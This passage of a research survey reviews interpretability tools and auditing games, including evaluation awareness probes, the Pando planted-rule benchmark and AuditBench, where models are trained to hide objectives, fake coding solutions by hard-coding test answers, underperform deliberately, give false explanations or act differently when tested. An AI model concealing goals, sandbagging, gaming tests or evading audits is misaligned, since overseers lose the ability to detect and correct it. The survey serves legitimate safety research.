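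The SAE evidence also involves more human selection than a list of meaningful features shows. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined by hand the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most after training. Most had no apparent connection with alignment and responded to things like particular tokens or conversation structure. But the meaningful ones were consistent across models. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while features for refusal and empathetic language fell.

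From these, the study chose about 30 candidates per model for steering. If steering with such candidates works, they can influence the behaviour. To show that their meanings were a good guide to which features matter, the study would also have to steer with features that changed just as much but look irrelevant.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Several studies have both probed for evaluation awareness and steered with it, but the two methods are often less independent than they look.

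*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting one task as a test and as ordinary use. It used this direction first as a probe and then, rescaled, for steering. If the prompts within each pair also differ in tone or layout, both the probe and steering results will reflect that difference. In one of the six models, the probe worked in the first few layers but was close to chance in the rest. This might mean the direction captured surface cues, which early layers represent most directly.

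*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) checked its steering vectors by using them as probes on a separate dataset. This guards against peculiarities of the original prompts, but steering and probing still test the same vector. The study also plotted how far each probe's score was from chance, regardless of sign, so a vector that consistently scores ordinary prompts as more test-like than real tests counts as a strong result.

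*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) has controls that concept-targeted attribution lacks. It compared its probes with classifiers given only a prompt's length or its special tokens, and with random probes with matching statistics. It trained probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers and kept the best layer for each dataset. The random probes were applied at those chosen layers, so their results were not selected as the best of 80.

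Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, added SAE features to the comparison, and these did not match the other evidence. Their probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.98, where 0.5 is chance, and still separated them after rewording that pushed the models' own answers below chance. Steering changed the results on three tasks, while random directions did not. But no SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe direction, and a feature at 0.20 would account for only 4% of the direction's squared length. The features that ranked highest responded to formatting.

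For sentiment, by contrast, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the SAE features in Gemma-2-2B most similar to a probe were also among those its selection methods ranked highest. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the probe and the selection methods used the same activations. But it shows that SAE features can align with a probe, so the mismatch for evaluation awareness needs an explanation.

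The model might spread evaluation awareness over many features, or the SAE might have missed it. The probe might also be detecting format, a possibility that results from models' own answers make hard to dismiss. Nayan and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B had mostly been recognising benchmark formatting when they told tests from ordinary use. On prompts that varied format and purpose separately, so that some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat, Gemma's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama's fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

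Nayan and colleagues also cite Devbunova, who found that standard probes trained on benchmark and chat prompts mainly track format too. Devbunova recovered a genuine signal by training on pairs in which format and purpose varied independently. Successful steering doesn't show that a standard probe tracks more than format, because steering along a formatting direction could also change how a model answers. The disagreement with the SAE is therefore a reason to retrain the probe on prompts like Devbunova's, then check whether steering along the new direction has the same effects.

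## Benchmarks with known variables and planted rules

When a probe and a dictionary disagree about evaluation awareness, researchers have no known answer to check them against. Benchmarks supply one. Some test whether a method can find the variables of an algorithm that researchers wrote down beforehand. In others, researchers train models to follow a secret rule and measure how much each tool helps an investigator recover it.

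### Scoring circuits and variables

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has two tracks. The circuit track compares methods for finding the components that carry out a task. The causal-variable track compares ways of dividing an activation into features and tests whether some of those features hold a particular variable. The tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

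Attribution does well on the circuit track. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of many sizes and average the gap between each circuit's faithfulness and 1. For name completion in Llama, the average gap is 0.74 for random circuits and 0.01 for the best attribution methods. On difficult science questions, the best method's gap is 0.18. Arora and colleagues point out that these circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLPs, which are much coarser units than neurons or dictionary features. The track therefore tests mechanism analysis without concept reading.

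The causal-variable track comes closer to combining concept reading with mechanism analysis. A researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the model's answers. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the units, carry a one if necessary, and add the tens. The researcher also specifies which features of the activation hold the carry, and tests the proposal with the same kind of swap that DAS uses.

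In 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the first sum changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. The researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, patches in the chosen features from 30 + 47, and counts a success if the model also answers 32. The score is the share of pairs that succeed.

Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of features. DAS learns its own directions. For three others, they trained a mask to select the units that best matched the algorithm from a ready-made set: neurons (here the plain coordinates of the activation), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or SAE features. The fifth swaps the whole activation. The table gives percentage scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Both question columns concern the right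 answer's position in the list of options.

| Features | Science questions | Simple multiple choice | Carry in addition | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 69 (82) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| SAE features | 55 (67) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

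DAS has an advantage because it trains directly on the quantity the benchmark measures, and a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use. Mueller and colleagues treat the DAS score as a ceiling for methods that learn features without supervision. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer because both rely on the same kind of mask. SAE features had a lower average score across layers than neurons in all 16 comparisons that Mueller and colleagues ran across tasks and models. In the best layer, SAE features did better three times, each time by one percentage point.

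An SAE with a mask is a combined method, since it selects learned features by their causal effect. In this benchmark, the same selection worked better without the SAE's dictionary. As in the probing studies, though, the researchers already knew which variable they were looking for.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the scores for the carry may be low because the models have no such variable or encode it non-linearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seemed to add numbers through parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size. The benchmark's variables are hypotheses about the model, so a low score can be evidence against the hypothesis rather than the method.

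SAE features may also do badly because each is a single direction that has to work across the whole activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides that space into as many as 32,000 regions, learned without labels, each with a centre and ten directions of local variation. This method beat SAEs on the benchmark, beat masking on five of eight tasks, and was often competitive with DAS. That suggests the SAE's assumptions about geometry are part of the problem, and that unsupervised features need not do worse than neurons.

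### Improvements from a shared task

The benchmark became the basis of an open competition, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams entered the circuit track and one the causal-variable track.

One circuit team, Mondorf and colleagues, combined several attribution methods. The table shows their results on a second circuit score, which is higher when circuits of different sizes favour the right answer. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits components that work against the right answer may favour that answer more strongly than the full model.

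| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Gradients averaged between two inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Gradients averaged between two activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| Mean of these three | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Mean of these three and a learned mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

On name completion, the mean of three methods beat each of them. On multiple choice, the mean scored well below the best method and about as badly as the worst. Averaging therefore isn't a safe way to combine methods when nobody knows which one is reliable on the task. Adding a learned mask, which selects the connections to keep, raised the multiple-choice score to slightly above that of the best single method. All of these methods are forms of mechanism analysis, so the gains don't show that concept reading would help.

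Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training examples. This improved several scores, including name completion in Llama, which rose from 2.08 to 2.39. But for multiple choice in Llama, their method's average gap from perfect faithfulness was 0.45, compared with 0.09 to 0.14 for the better gradient methods. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

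In the causal-variable track, Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear functions to DAS. For the country of a city in Llama, both of their versions raised the average score from 58 to 70. For the carry, a simple version scored 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map can find variables that are not in the model, as Sutter and colleagues proved. The more flexible version did about as well as the simpler one, so extra capacity alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Running the method on a network with random weights would test this more directly.

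### Planting a secret rule

High scores on these tracks show that a method can locate something a researcher has already described, but not that it would tell her anything new about an unfamiliar model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures that more directly by giving an investigator one tool and testing how well they then predict a model's decisions.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own randomly generated decision tree. The models answer yes-or-no questions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each case has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. The fields for a car include its brand, colour, condition (new or used), price and miles per gallon.

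A tree uses between one and four of the ten fields. The simplest have one test, such as answering yes if the car is used. With four fields, every path through the tree tests all four, but the order and thresholds can differ between paths. Each model trained on 100,000 examples in about a thousand wordings. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of new cases.

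They also controlled what the models would reveal about their rules:

- **Faithful explanation:** training taught the model to give its answer and then the true reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- **No explanation:** training taught the model only to answer yes or no.
- **Unfaithful explanation:** training taught the model to give the right answer with a confident false reason, taken from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one.

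The investigator was a fixed pair of language models. GPT-5.1 received ten cases with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus one tool's output on them, and wrote the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cases. Accuracy is the share of those 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's answer matched the fine-tuned model's. Because the cases and instructions stayed the same, the comparison measures how much each tool helped.

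### How prompting can look like interpretability

The three conditions address what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an investigator with an SAE discovers a model's rule and an investigator without one does not. The SAE may have revealed something that questioning the model would not. But the investigator may instead have seen a feature labelled "logging", asked the model about logging, and got the full rule in its answer. In that case, an ordinary question could have replaced the SAE, and a comparison that omitted such questions would overstate what the SAE adds.

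Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the uplift from any tool. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new case, when the investigator already has the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new case itself. If the investigator makes the best possible use of all this:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the explanation already contains everything the tool could add, I is zero and so is the gain. Otherwise, the limit is loose. A gain of five percentage points requires an I of at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, so the limit allows a visible improvement even when the tool adds very little information.

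The proof assumes an ideal investigator, which GPT-5.1 is not, so a tool could help it make better use of the ten examples without adding information. A simple program shows that there was room for this improvement. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that matched the ten examples, and predicted the remaining cases by a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it beat GPT-5.1's unaided accuracy by about two percentage points when the models gave no explanation. However, the program was built on the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, which a real investigator would not have.

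### Results with and without explanations

The next table gives the accuracy of each method. Relevance patching (RelP) is the attribution method that Arora and colleagues used to find circuits of neurons. The logit lens converts the activation at each layer into scores for the next word, as if it came from the last layer. "Asking for a reason" means starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue. The last column, which applies when there is no explanation, measures how well the fields in the inferred rule match those in the real one. It combines the share of named fields that are right with the share of right fields that the investigator named.

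| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful | Right fields, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Asking for a reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% |
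| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
| Vote of decision trees, without GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 68.0% |

Asking the model for a reason was the best method when the model had learned to explain itself truthfully, but it did harm when the model had learned to mislead. RelP was the best tool for a model that gave no explanation, raising accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and the score for naming the right fields by 16.8 points. The gain in accuracy is smaller partly because knowing the fields does not reveal the thresholds. On the hardest rules, with four fields, RelP raised the field score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

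RelP's advantage also depends on the choice of baseline. With unfaithful explanations, the vote of decision trees reached 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%, although RelP identified the right fields more often. Plain gradients were within about a percentage point of the vote in all three conditions. Internal access clearly helped GPT-5.1, but a better search over the examples could provide part of the same improvement.

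Both methods built on dictionary features combine concept reading with mechanism analysis. The SAE tool uses gradients to find the features that most influence the answer, then gives GPT-5.1 their labels. Circuit tracing supplies an attribution graph that links the input words to the yes-or-no answer through transcoder features. Neither method reliably did better than using no tool.

The SAE tool and circuit tracing also did worse than a method they both build on, gradients taken directly to the input words. Without explanations, these plain gradients gave an accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 74.9% for the SAE tool and 73.3% for circuit tracing. The 90% confidence intervals on accuracy are a little over two percentage points each way, so on this measure alone the SAE tool's shortfall could be noise. But the field scores are further apart, at 70.5% to 76.7% for plain gradients and 59.4% to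 67.0% for the SAE tool, allowing for uncertainty. Combining attribution with learned features lost much of the information that attribution had on its own.

### Where the signal disappeared

A model can represent a car's condition whether or not its rule uses it. To see how far each tool picked up what a model represents and what its rule uses, Zhong and colleagues scored how important the tool made each field look. They used the 80 car-decision models that had learned no explanation, and the five fields with two possible values. They then measured how much of the variation in scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used it.

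| Tool | Which field it is | Which value it has | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, strongest features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE, features unusual outside the text | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

An investigator needs the last column. RelP's scores depended mainly on whether the rule used a field, but the logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so the logit lens might give "condition" a high score in every model, including those whose rule doesn't use it.

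For example, when a model's rule depended only on whether the car was used, one of the SAE methods returned features with labels such as "describing condition", but also many others about brands, models and safety. These features respond when the text mentions their subject, so they look much the same whether or not that subject affects the decision. A probe has a similar fault when it finds a concept that the later layers never use.

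Ranking SAE features by gradient did not fix this, although it should move features with no influence on the answer down the list. For the same used-car model, the feature with the largest gradient score in the last layer was labeled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions", and the label of the second-ranked feature concerned legal standards. Even if both features affected the answer, GPT-5.1 could hardly infer a rule about used cars from those labels.

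Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features do not divide up the gradient well. Bad labels could also explain their result, because their test gave a field credit only when a feature's label mentioned it. The labels of the features ranked by gradient averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 mentions of a field per case, so the scores were nearly all zero and could hardly depend on anything. Training a classifier on the features' gradient scores, without their labels, would show whether the signal was still there. If it was, better labels might fix the method; otherwise, the problem would be in the dictionary itself.

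The variance analysis also left out circuit tracing, so its explanation for that method's poor result is inferred from similar tools. Some of the difference between circuit tracing and the gradient tools may come from how their outputs were presented to GPT-5.1. The circuit-tracing graphs were so large that Zhong and colleagues filtered them for relevant features and cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit the model's input limit. The gradient tools summed their scores by field, and Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5.1 in the prompt that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule.

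A second test covered all ten fields and compared each field's score in models that used it with its score in models that did not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, RelP averaged 0.90, gradients 0.85 and every SAE method about 0.50. But separating the models is easier than finding the rule of one unfamiliar model. RelP gave seat capacity an average score of 7.7 when the rule used it, and gave price an average of 7.3 when the rule did not use price. An investigator with only one model might easily mistake price for part of the rule.

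### An automated search for better combinations

In the main experiment, each investigator had only one tool. Zhong and colleagues also ran an automated search that could combine tools, which is the closest *Pando* comes to testing combinations more widely. They had Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs programs, improve the investigator over about 25 hours. It produced 78 versions for roughly $600 and tested them on car models that had learned no explanation.

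The starting version already combined gradients with asking for a reason, and scored 78.0%. Within minutes, Claude Code replaced the gradients with RelP, which added 0.8 percentage points. Later improvements came mostly from changing how the investigator used the information. One change generated simple candidate rules, such as a threshold on mileage, from the fields with the highest RelP scores, and showed how many of the ten examples each rule fitted. Others told GPT-5.1 to start with one or two fields and check its rule against every example.

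| Test | RelP alone: accuracy | Final version: accuracy | RelP alone: right fields | Final version: right fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, no explanation | 80.7% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.0% |
| Films and policy, no explanation | 79.2% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| All subjects, unfaithful explanation | 78.7% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap in every row. For cars, they run from 77.0% to 84.4% with RelP alone and from 79.4% to 86.0% with the final version. The improvement carried over to subjects that Claude Code had not used for development, which makes it less likely to be an accident of the car data. But the final version gained partly from better prompts and from a search over rules like the one behind the vote of decision trees, so its two extra percentage points can't be credited to combining interpretability methods.

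Claude Code also tried SAE features (including features ranked by gradient), attention weights, hidden activations and trained probes, but discarded them all. It spent one stretch of four and a half hours on such ideas, and every one made performance worse. Adding concept reading to attribution therefore did not help here, even when the investigator kept the attribution scores. The extra material may have led GPT-5.1 to rely less on the more useful scores, or lowered its accuracy simply by making the prompt longer.

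This is weak evidence about combinations in general. Claude Code explored a single path, so an unsuccessful early attempt may have steered it away from a better version of the same idea. Its measurements were also noisy. On a quick test with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another. Claude Code noticed this and switched to larger tests, but these still could not reliably detect an improvement of half a percentage point.

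### How far the results extend

The models in *Pando* have 2 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, and their rules are short and artificial. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures more worrying, since a tool that cannot recover a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to recover a complicated one in a large model. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, examines whether adding a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model may make it unrealistically easy to find. It concludes that success in finding the behaviour depends strongly on how researchers train it into the model. If planted rules are easier to find than natural behaviour, RelP's gain may not carry over to real investigations.

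But the setting is easier only for some methods. The cases name all ten fields, so GPT-5.1 already has a complete list of the concepts that could matter, and a dictionary cannot reveal a new one. Attribution benefits because the fields correspond to particular words. In a personal recap of *Pando* on LessWrong, one of its authors says that, for this reason, he would trust the negative results more than the positive ones. In the harassment sentence, by contrast, gradients might pick out every word of the quoted message without showing that the model had combined them into the concept of an insult.

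Zhong and colleagues used dictionaries trained on the model before fine-tuning. They did not retrain them, partly to limit costs and partly because they worried that training an SAE on the cases would in effect give it extra examples of the rule. This may have put the features at a disadvantage, because nothing in the SAE's training would lead it to dedicate a feature to the rule. To preserve the model's original representations, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning of some car models with one to three fields in their rules. The SAE tool still stayed within about two percentage points of the baseline, while RelP remained ahead. This makes damage to the original representations a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show what a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model would find.

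Circuit tracing may have had a further disadvantage because the fine-tuning changed only two kinds of matrix, both in the attention layers. One of these helps determine which tokens a head attends to, which is something attribution graphs do not explain. *Pando* did not include models with planted changes in their MLP layers, where transcoders might have done better.

The results also depend on the investigator's skill. GPT-5.1 had to infer a rule from lists of feature labels, and a more capable investigator might have found a pattern that it missed. Zhong and colleagues tried several SAE methods with different rankings and filters, and all scored close to the baseline, so one poor choice of output does not explain the result. But they gave the investigator ten random cases and did not let it choose its own. A person who suspected that a used-car feature mattered would change one car from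 new to used, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changed. GPT-5.1 could not run that test, so a tool that only suggests what to check next had less chance to prove useful.

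## Audits of hidden and naturally occurring behaviour

The investigator in *Pando* knew the ten fields that a rule could use. Someone who audits a commercial model has no such list, and the model might conceal what she is looking for. Researchers imitate this situation with an auditing game. One group trains a model to behave badly in a specific way and to deny it, and then investigators who haven't been told the behaviour try to find it. Because the trainers know the answer, they can measure how much each tool helps.

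Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model (the automated rater that guides training) and to hide this goal. Three of the four teams found the goal. Szablewski and colleagues list SAEs as one of several techniques used in the game and report that teams identified the goal by inspecting active features.

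The result does not show how much SAEs helped, because that would require a comparison with similar teams that had the same other techniques but no SAE. The sample is also small. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and teams cannot play again once they have learned the answer. Prompting alone is not always enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a game by Taylor and colleagues in which investigators without access to the models' internals could not identify the deliberately underperforming models.

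### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which investigated the model from the original game. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models with a wider range of behaviours. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behaviour exists in four versions, because they varied two parts of the training:

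- **How the model acquired the behaviour:** from transcripts of conversations that demonstrate it, or from invented documents that describe the model as having it.
- **How the model learned to conceal it:** by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies that reveal nothing, or by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises replies that confess.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the audited model and write instructions for it, and each condition gave it at most one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it listed ten guesses, and another language model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each condition covers 896 runs, with 16 per audited model.

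This measure is generous because a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. All 56 models also have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

Some of the tools only change how the agent prompts the model. Prefilling forces a reply to start with chosen words, text completion makes the model continue raw text outside any conversation, and user sampling makes it write the *user's* next message. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs for one of these techniques and returns all the outputs. The agent could also read 50 conversations between the model and Petri, a separate auditing program.

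Five tools use the model's internals: SAE features, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
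| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the models were trained. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, the five tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment, they made almost no difference. On KTO models, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

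Some of the gain may come from tuning the tools to the tested models, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of those models, all with SFT concealment. But half of those 12 were transcript-trained, and the tools did not help on transcript-trained models overall.

Since the agent could chat in every condition, a score below 35.5% means the extra tool made the agent worse. On the hardest models, those with transcript training and KTO concealment, nine of the 12 tools reduced success, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

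### What the agent did with the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' raw output without the agent and found that output pointing to the right behaviour often failed to improve the investigation. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out. Both versions used the same underlying technique, so the difference came from how many varied inputs were tried.

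Tools could also distract the agents. Agents with the Petri conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those with the conversations tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models confess to misconduct they had not learned, and the agent followed these false leads. A direction meant to reveal a concept thus produced an error that the investigation built on.

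Accurate evidence helps an audit only if it leads to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to fake solutions by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The SAE's features had labels such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

The strongest evidence for SAEs comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when someone discusses specific legislation. In the document-trained version with SFT concealment, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

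The SAE tool always returned features from the same 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose different text. Other SAE tools need not have these limits. Features from such prompts may not reveal a behaviour that depends on context. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internal tools found this, but scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work there.

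### A second attempt at honesty steering

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, built a different version of the tool and got the opposite result to the table, where steering towards honesty appears to harm an audit.

The original tool took the difference between the last-token activations for one honest and one dishonest reply and added it to every token's activations at layer 40. Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which an assistant has made a mistake and the affected user asks about it. They collected an honest and a dishonest reply to each scenario and trained a probe to separate the two kinds of reply, then tried every layer and chose layer 26.

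They also changed the steering rule. Let ρ be a token's position along the probe direction and m the boundary between dishonest and honest. Tokens above m stay as they are. For tokens below it, one rule moves ρ to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary:

new position = ρ + 2α(m − ρ)

With m = 0 and α = 1, a token at −1 moves to 1. Herbster and colleagues selected α = 4 for Llama, which moves the same token to 7 but a token at −0.1 only to 0.7, so the tokens that look most dishonest change most.

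They tested both rules on the document-trained models. The last row of the table comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' results on the same two groups.

| Added to ordinary chat | Document-trained models: behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 42–44% |
| Original honesty steering | 35–39% |
| New honesty steering | 83–91% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 83–87% |

One tool hurt the investigator at first, but roughly doubled the investigator's success after its implementation was changed. Adding scaffolding took text completion from no benefit to the highest overall score. Both improvements are much larger than the 6.7-point average gain from the internal tools in their most favourable group. A weak result for one version of a method is therefore poor evidence about the method. This applies to the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle in AuditBench, because Sheshadri and colleagues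 tested each in a single agent configuration.

Herbster and colleagues credit both the steering rules and the new contrast data, but the audit does not separate the effects of these from the effect of changing the layer. Their results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, suggest that the selective rules were not essential. Llama scored 53.6% without steering. The new selective rules raised this to 81.2% and 75.5%, while adding the new vector to every token raised it to 77.1%.

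Herbster and colleagues showed this gain only on document-trained models, which are the easiest in the benchmark, and did not test the transcript-trained ones. On the models they tested, the improved steering only roughly matches scaffolded text completion, which needs no access to the model's internals. The two papers also report different baselines for the original steering tool. Sheshadri and colleagues put it at about 29% on the SFT group, 11 points below chat alone, but the difference between the papers' baselines is small next to the improvement.

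Discovery rates also do not reflect false confessions, because a run counts as a success if one of ten guesses is right. False confessions are a concern because the fixed-target rule steers the model so strongly. At the selected strength, the target is 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply, and the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from about 82% to 66%. As with patches that push activations out of range, success does not show that the model normally uses the direction in this way. An auditor can still check a confession by looking for the behaviour without steering.

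The new tool combines a probe with an intervention: it uses the probe to set where and how far to steer. But it doesn't trace how the model computes the hidden behaviour, so it provides little evidence about what a circuit would add.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

All of these behaviours were planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for behaviour that nobody had trained into a model on purpose. Their pipeline, CHIVE, works in four steps:

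1. It collects 30 replies from the model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines each one.
3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. For each edit, the pipeline collects 30 new replies and counts how many show the behaviour.
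4. A judge checks whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called "randomNum(max, min)". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. It had evidently relied on the input names, because it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged.

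Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. It estimated the probability that the claim was true. The edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points for true claims and at most 15 for false ones. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits the investigator thought worth trying.

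Some predictors could also call one tool up to five times. The tools were SAE features with their labels, an activation oracle, and a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. The table gives the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
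| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

The steering result raises the question of whether better versions of these tools would have helped. Karvonen and colleagues did more than most to rule this out. When they varied the number of tool calls and token positions, the difference from the baseline ranged from −0.012 to +0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and it found no uplift. However, these changes affect only how the predictor uses a tool, not what the tool learned in its own training.

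### Cause and effect without the link between them

To find out why the tools didn't help, Karvonen and colleagues examined the descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder. For each claim, these almost always mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but they rarely connected the two. Of 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions that the predictor had requested stated the causal link for only three, or 0.6%. Searching the descriptions for every token raised the share only to 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens was not the reason the link was missing.

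The descriptions contained at least one vaguer hint for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the conversation improved its score by 0.001, so most of what they contained was already visible in the conversation.

The predictor often treated a missing link as evidence that no link existed. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did have one.

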